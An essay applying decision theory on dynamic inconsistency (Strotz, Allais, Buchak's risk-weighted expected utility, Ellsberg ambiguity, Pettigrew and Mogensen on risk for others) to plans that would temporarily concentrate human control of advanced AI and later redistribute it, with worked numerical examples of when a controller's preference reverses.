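# Dynamic inconsistency and plans to concentrate control of AI temporarily

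## Plans in stages, and why a planner can come to disagree with them

Dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between the plan a person makes and the choices the same person later wants to make. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the 1950s, mostly through small cases such as a household's savings, a drinker's resolution, or a bet on the colour of a ball. It also bears on the governance of artificial intelligence, where some proposals, called *staged plans* here, would first concentrate control of advanced AI in one project and later redistribute it.

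A project might take control of the most capable AI systems for five years and promise to share that control out again afterwards. A *planner* decides at the start whether to go ahead. A *controller* holds the power on the due date and can either *keep* it or *redistribute* it. These can be different people, but we first assume that one person fills both roles and values every outcome exactly as much in year five as in year zero. Will this person still think the promise is worth honouring in year five?

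A planner who follows the standard theory of rational choice, and meets no surprises, will still agree with the plan when its later stages arrive. Planners with certain attitudes to risk or to unknown odds can come to disagree with their own plans. Those attitudes are common, and some philosophers defend them as rational.

### Four reasons for breaking the promise

Power may change the person who holds it. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but predicts that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island for good. His preferences change, as a controller's might after five years of getting used to command. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955), which began the modern literature, describes a roughly similar case. Strotz asked whether a consumer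 who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it. The answer is generally no if the consumer discounts pleasures by their distance from the present at a rate that isn't constant, because by tomorrow, Strotz wrote, "he is a different person with a new discount function".

A promise can also fail because interests change, even if values don't. At the start, the planner needs other parties' consent, money or computer chips, and a promise to redistribute helps to obtain them. Five years later, the controller already has these things and gains nothing by keeping the promise. This ordinary commitment problem can arise without any unusual attitude to risk. It gets worse when the planner and controller are different people. Strotz imagined a family of brothers in which the eldest divides an estate's income each year, then dies and is succeeded by the next eldest. Each brother weighs the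 others' welfare in his own way. Knowing this, the current head may put the estate into an irrevocable trust, or give his favourites much more while he can.

A planner can also depart from the original intention because of new information. If the intended recipients have collapsed into civil war by year four, a sensible planner would never have wanted the handover to go ahead in that event. Decision theorists do not count this as inconsistency, because a plan in their sense already covers such events. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* defines a plan as specifying a choice for every point the planner might reach, under every chance event that might lead there. "Redistribute in year five" is therefore shorthand for a longer plan that includes what to do if the recipients have collapsed, and a controller who keeps power in that event may be following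 the plan exactly.

In the remaining case, values, interests and information are all as the planner foresaw, and the controller reaches exactly the point the plan provided for. Yet the controller now prefers the option the plan rejected. The controller has learned that some possible events did not happen, but the planner had already allowed for that when choosing what to do at this point. The preference changes because the controller evaluates gambles as wholes, so removing some possible outcomes can reverse the ranking of the options that remain. Economists call both this and Strotz's problem "dynamic inconsistency". Shefrin (2025) uses the term for both but distinguishes people who repeatedly put a task off until tomorrow from people who decide which risks they will accept and then change their minds as the contingencies play out. Only the second kind of reversal can affect a planner whose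 values, interests and expectations all stay the same.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser never reverses

A decision tree shows how such a reversal could arise, and why the standard theory rules it out. Square nodes stand for choices, round nodes for chance events. Here is a staged plan cut down to its smallest form:

```
             p
        o---------[ ]--- redistribute ---> A
        |          |
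        |          +---- keep -----------> B
        | 1 - p
        +--------------------------------> Q
```

The project succeeds with probability p, and the controller then reaches the due date holding power. Otherwise, the project fails before that date and the outcome is Q. A and B may also be gambles, since nobody knows for certain how the world would fare under either option.

The standard theory ranks options by *expected utility* (EU). Write u for the utility of an outcome, P for the planner's probabilities, and f(s) for the outcome of option f if the world is in state s. Then

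EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. At the start, the plan to redistribute is worth p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(Q), and the plan to keep is worth p·EU(B) + (1 − p)·EU(Q). Subtract one from the other and the Q terms cancel, which leaves p·[EU(A) − EU(B)].

If the project succeeds, the controller uses Bayes' rule to drop the states in which the project failed and divide the probability of every other state by p. The remaining states keep their relative probabilities, so A and B have the same expected utilities as before. The difference between them is now EU(A) − EU(B), which is the earlier difference without the factor p. As long as p is above zero, the two differences have the same sign, so whichever option was better in the plan is still better when the controller has to choose.

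Suppose, for illustration, that redistributing power yields a certain utility of 60, keeping it yields an even chance of 100 or 0, and failing to gain it yields 20. Let p, the probability of success, be 0.4. At the start, the plan to redistribute has an expected utility of 36 and the plan to keep power has 32. When the time comes to choose, the figures are 60 and 50. If the utility of failure were 90 instead of 20, the starting figures would be 78 and 74, which are still four points apart, so the outcome of failure doesn't affect the comparison.

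Two axioms express this indifference to the shared branch. The *independence axiom* concerns gambles with given probabilities: A is at least as good as B if and only if a gamble giving A with probability p, and otherwise Q, is at least as good as one giving B with probability p, and otherwise Q. It must hold for every Q and every p above zero. The statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle* covers acts whose probabilities nobody has supplied. It compares two pairs of acts:

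| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Anyone who finds g at least as good as f must find g′ at least as good as f′, because swapping Z for W does not change how the two acts in each pair differ. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe the two principles as conceptually very close and say the main difference is whether the framework comes with probabilities.

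### Two rules that weigh the gamble as a whole

Many people violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the 1950s. The first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise, and most people prefer the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced, in both options, by an 89% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility.

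This differs from ordinary caution, which expected utility handles well. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk having nothing. Alice's caution comes from her utility function, which flattens out above $50, and a planner like her never reverses a plan, no matter how cautious she is. Bob's caution is about the spread of the gamble's outcomes, and expected utility cannot represent it.

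Buchak's own rule, *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), supplies one. Take a gamble that yields x₁ or something at least as good, x₂, and let p be the probability of x₂. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of that improvement and r is the *risk function*. Buchak requires that r(0) = 0, that r(1) = 1, and that r never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. A person who gives extra weight to the worst outcome has a convex r, such as r(p) = p².

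Suppose Bob's utility equals the number of dollars he receives, and he uses this function. The coin toss is then worth 0 + (0.5)² × 100 = 25 to him, although its expected utility is 50. Bob should accept any sure sum above $25 in place of the toss, even though he believes the coin is fair and values the second $50 as much as the first.

The same method works for gambles with more outcomes. REU starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. For example, a gamble might pay $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. It is certain to pay at least $1, with a one-half chance of at least $1 more and a one-quarter chance of a further $2. Its REU is therefore 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375, compared with an expected utility of 2.

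The rule also fits Allais's choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and still using r(p) = p², the certain million scores 1 and its rival 0.9901. In the other pair, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121. An extra one-point risk of getting nothing counts for more when the alternative is certainty than when nothing is already the likely result. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that the weight on an outcome depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. The rule violates independence because of that second dependence. Changing the prize on a branch that two gambles share can change the rank, and therefore the weight, of every other prize.

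Buchak holds that r describes how a person pursues several aims when they can't be sure of achieving them all, and that it is neither a belief about the odds nor a desire for more or less risk. If that is right, a planner can keep the same beliefs, desires and risk attitude for five years, apart from updating on foreseen events, and still be open to a reversal. An EU theorist can reply that the only rational way to weigh possibilities is by their probabilities. That would make the planner's attitude irrational, but it wouldn't follow that the attitude had changed.

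The other departure from expected utility concerns *ambiguity*, uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix the probabilities. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, illustrate it with a bakery's delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs with a thousand cupcakes. If the stairs are low, one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, but if they are high, ten are broken, which the client won't. Carrying on yields a utility of 10,000 in the good case and −10,000 in the bad one, while turning back yields 0. Stopping to check reduces the utility by 4,999, leaving 5,001 if the robot then carries on and −4,999 if it turns back. To maximize expected utility, the robot should turn back if the high stairs have a 51% probability and carry on if the low stairs do, but it has no evidence for either figure.

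One response is to keep a whole set C of admissible probability functions and rank each option by its worst showing. This is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989:

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s)).

If C contains one function that assigns probability 1 to the low stairs and another that assigns probability 1 to the high stairs, carrying on scores −10,000, checking scores −4,999 and turning back scores 0, so the robot should turn back. The rule can violate the sure-thing principle for much the same reason as Buchak's. A branch that both options share can affect which probability function gives the lowest figure, so changing that branch can change the probabilities the rule uses to compare the other branches.

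### What a theory without independence must give up

Three conditions on choice in decision trees each seem reasonable on their own. *Dynamic consistency* requires that, at each later choice, a person still prefer what the original plan prescribed there. *Consequentialism* requires a person to base each choice only on what can still happen, ignoring branches already ruled out. (It has little to do with the ethical doctrine of the same name.) *Reduction* requires a person to value a gamble with several stages by the overall probabilities of its outcomes, so that a one-half chance of a one-half chance of a prize is as good as a quarter chance of it.

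Lotito retells an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that shows how they conflict. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw orange, you receive a prize Q. If you draw white, you may take either $1 million for sure or a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 you announce what you will do if the ball is white. At 9:00 you draw a white ball, and at 9:05 you choose.

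If Q is $1 million, then by reduction, announcing the sure million amounts to a certain $1 million, and announcing the lottery amounts to the gamble that most people refuse in Allais's first pair. Someone with Allais's preferences therefore plans to take the sure million. If Q is $0, announcing the sure million amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million, and announcing the lottery amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million, so the same person plans to take the lottery.

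By 9:05 the ball has turned out to be white, so the person can no longer win Q. In both versions they now choose between a sure $1 million and the lottery, with no other outcomes possible, so consequentialism requires the same choice in both. But the plans differ, so either choice breaks one of them. Choosing the lottery breaks the plan made when Q was $1 million, and choosing the sure $1 million breaks the plan made when Q was nothing.

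This conflict is general, by a theorem that goes back to the economist Peter Hammond. As Etchart-Vincent (2002) states it in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, for complete, transitive and continuous preferences that satisfy reduction and consequentialism, dynamic consistency holds if and only if independence does. Hammond took this as an argument for expected utility, but Etchart-Vincent points out that a person who rejects independence may keep dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism or reduction instead. In a staged plan, the failed branch corresponds to the orange balls. A planner who violates independence may care, when making the plan, about how bad failure would be, but a controller who looks only forward no longer takes that into account.

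### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A theory such as REU ranks gambles. Thoma observes in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that this is not enough to guide someone through a decision tree, because the options at an early node are branches that contain further choices. The person also needs a rule for dealing with their own later decisions.

Strotz described the alternatives in 1955. A person who does not recognise the conflict picks the best plan today and the best plan again tomorrow, and so moves from one plan to another. Later writers call this *naive* or myopic choice. A person who does recognise the conflict can follow what Strotz called consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan they will not carry through and choosing the best of the rest. Hammond renamed this *sophisticated* choice in 1976 and extended it well beyond consumer spending. Strotz's other remedy was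 precommitment, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Any arrangement that does this is a *commitment device*.

The philosopher Edward McClennen later introduced *resolute* choice in his work of the 1980s and his 1990 book. A resolute chooser foresees the change of preference, adopts the plan that looks best at the start anyway, and carries it out despite the new preference, without a rope or penalty to enforce it.

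Hammond's example of an addictive drug shows how the three kinds of chooser differ. Someone would most like to try the drug and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. Once they start, however, they will prefer to continue. The naive chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. The sophisticated chooser predicts that they would not stop, so they never start. The resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops as planned. In this example the drug changes the person's tastes, but McClennen extended the same three attitudes to people whose preferences reverse only because they violate the independence axiom.

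In that setting, the naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency and the resolute chooser gives up consequentialism. Writers disagree about the sophisticated chooser. Lotito says this person gives up reduction, since the plan they adopt can differ from their choice between one-shot gambles with the same overall probabilities. Etchart-Vincent says the sophisticated chooser may violate dynamic consistency, because they may not carry out the plan they ranked best at the start. Who is right depends largely on whether "the original plan" means the plan a person would most like to follow or the one they adopt. Lotito is right on the second reading, which seems better for promises because nobody breaks a promise by failing to do something they never agreed to do.

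Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists take rationality to require sophistication. Suppose a planner will prefer to keep power when the date for redistributing it arrives. A naive planner starts the project, sincerely intending to redistribute power, and then keeps it. A resolute planner starts the project and redistributes power despite preferring not to. A sophisticated planner who expects this preference and has no commitment device must rule out "start, then redistribute" and decide whether starting the project and never giving up power is better than not starting it at all.

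## A risk-averse planner who promises to redistribute

An example with invented figures shows how a planner can promise to redistribute power and later prefer to keep it. The best future has a utility of 100, the worst has a utility of 0, and the planner's risk function is r(p) = p². If nobody ever concentrates control of AI, the world has a 0.78 chance of the best future and a 0.22 chance of the worst.

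If the project concentrates control, there is a 0.5 chance that all goes well whatever the controller does, an outcome worth 100. Otherwise, the outcome is still in doubt on the date when redistribution is due, and the controller has to choose. Keeping power secures a mediocre future worth 45. Redistributing it gives a 0.6 chance of 100 and a 0.4 chance of 0.

### The ranking at the start and on the due date

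If the planner concentrates control and plans to redistribute it, things may go well (0.5), or they may stay in doubt and redistribution may then succeed (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). This plan has a 0.8 chance of reaching the best future, which is worth 100, so its risk-weighted expected utility is 0.8² × 100 = 64. Never concentrating control has a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.78² × 100 = 60.84. Concentrating control and keeping it guarantees 45 and adds an even chance of 55 more, for a total of 45 + 0.5² × 55 = 58.75. The planner therefore starts the project and sincerely promises to redistribute.

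Suppose the due date arrives with the outcome still in doubt. Keeping power is worth 45 and redistributing it is worth 0.6² × 100 = 36, so a controller who considers only what can still happen will want to keep it.

| | REU, with r(p) = p² | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | | |
| Concentrate, then redistribute | 64 | 80 |
| Never concentrate | 60.84 | 78 |
| Concentrate, then keep | 58.75 | 72.5 |
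| **On the due date, outcome in doubt** | | |
| Redistribute | 36 | 60 |
| Keep | 45 | 45 |

An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs and utilities ranks the three plans in the same order as the REU planner at the start, and later redistributes as promised. This person scores redistributing 7.5 points above keeping control at the start and 15 points above it when the promise falls due. The REU planner scores redistributing 5.25 points higher at the start, but scores keeping control 9 points higher when the promise falls due, having learned only that the easy success did not happen. By acting on the new preference, the REU planner carries out the plan they ranked last at the start, below never concentrating control.

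If keeping is worth k, the planner's preference reverses for every k between 36 and 52, not just 45. At the start, the plan to keep is worth k + 0.25 × (100 − k), or 25 + 0.75k, which is less than 64 if k is below 52. On the due date, keeping beats redistributing if k is above 36. The planner prefers redistributing on both dates if k is below 36, and keeping on both dates if k is above 52, in which case a promise to redistribute would be insincere from the outset. An expected-utility maximiser prefers keeping on either date only if k is above 60.

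The width of that range depends on how likely the easy success seemed at the start. If g is its probability and s is the chance that redistribution succeeds, the same two comparisons put the lower limit at 100s² and the width at 200gs(1 − s)/(1 + g) points. With s still at 0.6, the range is 22.7 points wide for a planner who thought the easy success 90% likely and 4.4 points wide for one who thought it 10% likely. Initial optimism therefore makes a reversal possible in more cases, although an optimist is also less likely to reach the point where it happens.

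Whether the planner reverses also depends on how cautious the planner is. With the original figures and a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵃ, the planner reverses only when a is between about 1.56 and 2.9. Less cautious planners (lower a) redistribute as promised, while more cautious ones (higher a) would concentrate power and intend from the start to keep it.

### Why losing the good branch changes the ranking

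Comparing each option with a project that yields 100 if the easy success happens and 0 otherwise shows where the change comes from. That project's REU is 0.5² × 100 = 25. Redistribution raises the chance of 100 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the weight on those 100 points rises from 0.25 to 0.64, which adds 39. Keeping makes the first 45 points certain instead of an even chance, so their weight rises from 0.25 to 1, which adds 33.75.

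Redistribution does well in this comparison because r(p) = p² gets steeper as p rises. Raising the probability of 100 from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.39 to its weight, while raising it from 0 to 0.3 adds only 0.09. The good branch supplied the first 0.5. Once that branch is gone, redistribution gives a 0.6 chance of 100, which has a weight of only 0.36. Keeping now adds its full 45 points, because the good branch no longer provides any of them.

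So the value of redistribution to the planner depends on whether the good branch is still open. While it was open, redistribution was worth as much as a sure 52 on the doubtful branch, and afterwards it is worth a sure 36. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses this feature in reply to the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who objects that people who follow REU lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. An expected-utility maximiser can work out what a later choice is worth and replace it with that number in the decision tree. A planner who tried this with REU, putting 36 in place of the later gamble, would value the whole plan 12 points too low.

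The example also requires keeping power to be the safe option. If keeping power instead gave a 0.67 chance of 100 and otherwise 0, it would still be worth about 45 on the due date, against 36 for redistributing. But at the start, the plan to keep power would have a 0.835 chance of 100, compared with 0.8 for the plan to redistribute, so the planner would never have promised to redistribute. When 100 and 0 are the only possible outcomes, a planner with any risk function that rises with p ranks plans by their chance of 100, just as an expected utility maximizer does, so the planner's preference cannot reverse.

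What the theory recommends can therefore depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) raises a similar objection to REU in general. Thoma and Weisberg argue that small, simplified problems motivate the theory, but that by its nature it applies to complete descriptions of what might happen. They find that on one natural way of completing the Allais gambles, Buchak's model is risk-seeking. For a staged plan, this source of reversal weakens or disappears if a future under one continuing controller could be wonderful or terrible, rather than mediocre and safe.

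### The Allais paradox and the branch that disappears

Allais's gambles have the same structure. The 89% branch that both options share corresponds to the easy success, the sure million to keeping power, and the riskier chance of $5 million to redistributing it. But the preference reverses in the opposite direction. Someone who will get $1 million on the shared branch plans to take the sure million. Once they learn that the shared branch is gone, they prefer the risky option, because with the same utilities as before, the sure million is worth 1 and a 10/11 chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Ahmed describes this pattern in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*.

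The directions differ because Allais's shared branch pays the same as the safe option, whereas the easy success pays as much as the best outcome. The staged plan would match Allais's case if the ruled-out branch were worth 45, the same as keeping power, and redistribution had a 0.7 chance of success. (At 0.6, the planner would prefer to keep power on both dates.) Planning to keep power then guarantees 45. Planning to redistribute gives a 0.85 chance of at least 45 and a 0.35 chance of 100, which is worth 0.85² × 45 + 0.35² × 55 = 39.25, so the planner intends to keep power. On the due date, keeping power is still worth 45 but redistributing is worth 0.7² × 100 = 49, so the planner now wants to give power away.

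The planner at first refuses to redistribute, because doing so would expose a guaranteed 45 to a 0.15 chance of nothing in return for a 0.35 chance of 55 more. Once the middling branch is ruled out, both chances double. This makes redistribution more attractive, because the weight on the extra 55 quadruples, from 0.1225 to 0.49, while the weight lost on the first 45 points less than doubles, from 0.2775 to 0.51.

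If the ruled-out branch is a catastrophe worth 0, a planner whose risk function is a power of p does not reverse at all. Let q be the probability of escaping the catastrophe. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the possible utilities after an escape, from worst to best, with x₀ = 0 and none of them negative, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ after an escape. Then any plan is worth

Σ (qPᵢ)ᵃ · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) = qᵃ · Σ Pᵢᵃ · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁),

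which is its value after the escape multiplied by qᵃ. Every plan has the same multiplier, so the order can't change. With the original figures and q = 0.5, redistributing is worth 9 and keeping 11.25 at the start, each a quarter of its later value.

| Value of the ruled-out branch | Chance that redistribution succeeds | At the start: redistribute / keep | On the due date: redistribute / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
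| 100 | 0.6 | 64 / 58.75 | 36 / 45 |
| 45 | 0.7 | 39.25 / 45 | 49 / 45 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 9 / 11.25 | 36 / 45 |

In these examples, disappointment can lead the controller to break the promise. A controller whose project has missed an easy success may now prefer to keep power, while one whose project has narrowly escaped disaster ranks the options as before.

### Is the change of mind a mistake?

At the start, the planner in the first example prefers redistributing control to keeping it, even though, whatever they learn later, they will think keeping it is at least as good. If things go well, it makes no difference which they had planned, and if things stay in doubt, they will prefer to keep control.

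Ahmed treats this as a violation of *event-wise dominance*, the principle that you should prefer one option to another now if you would find it at least as good whichever of several events occurred, and better given one of them. In support, Ahmed argues that if you prefer lottery ticket X to ticket Y, you should surely also prefer a coin toss between X and a fixed prize to a coin toss between Y and the same prize.

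Buchak accepts only a weaker principle, which compares options in each complete state of the world. "Still in doubt" is not a complete state, because it covers both worlds where redistribution would succeed and worlds where it would fail. Redistributing is better in the first group and keeping control is better in the second, so the weaker principle favours neither plan. Buchak adds that accurate news can still lead a person to choose the worse option. In a world where redistribution would have succeeded, learning that the outcome is in doubt raises the controller's probability of ending with nothing from 0.2 to 0.4 and leads the controller to reject redistribution. On this view, the earlier and later preferences each suit what the person knows at the time, and neither viewpoint is better.

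Ahmed finds the shift "entirely irrational", because the planner can foresee it and it results just from learning whether one event occurred. That is a serious objection to REU as an account of what people ought to prefer. But it gives little reassurance that the controller will keep the promise, since a controller can break it just as easily if its preferences are irrational.

Thoma gives a different reason to expect less trouble, arguing in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that someone who counts all the gambles they expect to face in life will act almost like an expected-utility maximiser. Her example is a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, one bet is worth −$25, while a hundred together are worth more than $4,000, not far below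 their expected gain of $5,000. This reasoning works for small, repeated risks. If one decision about the control of AI outweighs everything else the planner will ever decide, other gambles can do little to average it out.

### Caution on other people's behalf

A planner who concentrates control of AI takes risks on behalf of everyone else, and it isn't obvious that the planner's own risk aversion should affect the decision. Even someone who accepts REU for private decisions might think that morality requires maximising expected utility.

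In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that caution should be the default when we choose for others. Suppose an acquaintance has a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain with a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose either for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk you don't know, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

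Buchak treats risk attitudes differently from tastes. If you are buying someone ice cream and know that most people prefer chocolate, that is a reason to buy chocolate. But Buchak thinks that knowing most people would accept the heat is not enough if a sizeable minority would refuse it. Under Buchak's *Risk Principle*, we should therefore use a person's own risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak's reason is that anyone who would have done better under another choice can ask for a justification, and the worse their outcome, the stronger the justification has to be.

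Buchak has suggested elsewhere that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the reasonable limit. The function r(p) = p² gives a ratio of three to one, which is within that limit. A power function with a ratio of five to one has an exponent of about 2.6. With that exponent, the planner's preference in the first example still reverses. At the start, redistributing is worth 56.2 and keeping is worth 54.2, but on the due date redistributing is worth 26.7 and keeping is worth 45.

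Buchak's argument for the Risk Principle deals with one-off choices, such as the one about the injured shoulder. In a staged plan, a planner who follows the principle out of concern for others will promise to redistribute, but a controller who follows it for the same reason will want to break the promise, because if redistribution failed, people left with 0 could ask why they had not been given the safe 45. A controller could therefore break the promise without being greedy or loving power.

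Under the other half of the principle, if the controller knows that the people affected would accept the gamble, their attitude overrides the cautious default. For people who are neutral about risk, redistributing is worth 60 and keeping control is worth 45, so they would favor redistributing. A controller who invokes caution on others' behalf should therefore first find out what risks they are willing to take.

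But they will rarely all agree, and the Risk Principle covers only decisions for one person. Buchak extends it to society by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone and all had the default attitude to risk. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the equal-chance assumption as untenable.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines the leader of eight roped climbers, who must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are too risk-averse to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. But he doesn't think the most cautious person should always prevail, because a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would refuse a risk shouldn't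 rule it out. He proposes that when a decision could harm people, the decision-maker should average their risk functions, giving more weight to those of the risk-averse.

Averaging people's risk functions can create a reversal that no member of the group would make alone. Suppose one person is neutral about risk and another uses r(p) = p², and the group weights their functions by one third and two thirds. In the catastrophe example, the neutral person always prefers redistributing and the cautious person always prefers keeping. The group's function is p/3 + 2p²/3, which is not a power of p, so the proof above doesn't apply. The group at first values redistributing at 16 and keeping at 15. Once it has escaped the catastrophe, it values redistributing at 44 and keeping at 45, so its preference reverses.

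Pettigrew's paper is about *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are protecting and improving the long-term future. In his model, a long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an equally long miserable one, as bad as the other is good, has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion, so expected utility strongly favours it. But with the risk function r(p) = p¹·⁵, the miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. A planner with that function should prefer to hasten a peaceful extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to think this refutes longtermist ethics, but he remains agnostic.

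In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) denies that respect for people's risk attitudes supports such conclusions. We can combine risk and numbers of people either by adding up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applying a risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does, or by working out what the gamble is worth to each person and adding up those values.

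In an example from Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title, two people each have a welfare of 5 and the risk function r(p) = p². A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Applying the risk function to total welfare favours the toss, because the total would certainly rise from 10 to 11. But each person values the toss at only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep their 5. Nebel (2021), in *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, finds a similar conflict in Buchak's approach, which can recommend choices that everyone affected would reject.

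Mogensen argues that respecting risk attitudes means siding with the two people, which raises two problems. First, anyone who cares only about how good the outcomes are, as the longtermists in Pettigrew's argument do, can't prefer an option that is certain to produce less total welfare. Second, the method fails when a choice affects who will exist, because someone who doesn't exist in some outcomes has no welfare level there to put into the formula.

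Mogensen tries valuing each possible population separately and then combining the results. In one case, adding a person with a life worth living, and changing nothing else, lowers a gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because the method replaces a set of possible outcomes with its REU, the same shortcut that made the staged plan's value 12 points too low.

In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew responded to an earlier draft by arguing, as Mogensen reports it, that we owe others a justification for the risk function we use, but not for each choice we make with it. Mogensen answers with a lottery in which two people's total welfare is the same whichever of two gambles we choose for them, but both prefer the same gamble. Someone who chose the other gamble for their benefit would still be disregarding what they both wanted. This answer seems right if we adopted a cautious risk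 function out of respect for them.

The objection is weaker against a staged plan if everyone would fare equally well or badly in each outcome and the plan doesn't affect who is born. Each person then faces the same gamble as the planner, and both ways of adding up give the same ranking. But redistributing power would probably help some people more than others, and a plan that shapes the long-term future will affect who is born. A planner who wants to defend caution will then need a reason other than respect for the risk attitudes of the people affected.

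## A planner who does not know the odds

The planner in the last section knew the probability of every outcome. A real planner would have little evidence for a figure such as a 60% chance that redistribution succeeds, and experts might disagree widely about it. Aversion to this kind of uncertainty can also lead someone to promise to redistribute power and later prefer to keep it, even if they don't mind risks with known odds.

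### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red or if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is either red or yellow, or $100 if it is either black or yellow?

People very often bet on red in the first pair and on "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. No probabilities can justify both choices, since the first makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in the amount both bets pay if yellow is drawn.

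Some economists, including Samuelson, told Ellsberg that they would follow the axioms even here. Others, including Savage himself, at least when Ellsberg last tested him, stood by their choices after thinking the conflict through. Ellsberg's explanation was that people care how good their information is, as well as which event it makes more likely. He expected ambiguity to matter where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and his examples include the results of research and "the performance of a new President". Information about how well one project or many governments would use advanced AI is surely of this kind too.

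Maxmin expected utility fits the usual choices. Let b be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Each value of b gives one *prior*, a probability function that the person considers admissible before learning more. If $100 has a utility of 100, a bet on red is worth 33.3 under every prior, and a bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case, when the urn has no black balls. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 33.3 in the worst case, when the urn has no yellow balls, and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 66.7 under every prior.

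### The urn as a staged plan

The colours can stand for three states of the world. In state R, only the project's leaders would govern well. In state B, only a plural government, with power spread among many parties, would govern well. In state Y, either would. As in the urn, R has a known probability of 1/3, while B and Y share the other 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Governing well is worth 100 and governing badly is worth 0.

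| | R (1/3) | B (b) | Y (2/3 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate, then keep | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Concentrate, then redistribute | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At the start, the plan to redistribute is worth 66.7, because B and Y have a combined probability of 2/3, however it is divided between them. The plan to keep power is worth only 33.3, since Y might be impossible. The planner therefore promises to redistribute.

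Suppose that by the due date events have shown that Y is false. A crisis might have shown that one of the two arrangements would go badly, without revealing which. The controller applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately, a method economists call *prior-by-prior* or full Bayesian updating. The probability of B goes from b to b/(1/3 + b), which can range from 0 to 2/3, and the remaining probability goes to R. Keeping power is still worth 33.3, but redistributing it is worth 0.

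At the start, the planner didn't need to know how likely B was, because plural government works in both B and Y, and any decrease in the probability of B meant an equal increase in the probability of Y. Once Y is ruled out, a controller who judges by the worst case must consider the prior that gave B zero probability. Someone with a single prior would never reverse. They would prefer redistributing on both dates if b was above 1/3, and keeping on both dates if it was below.

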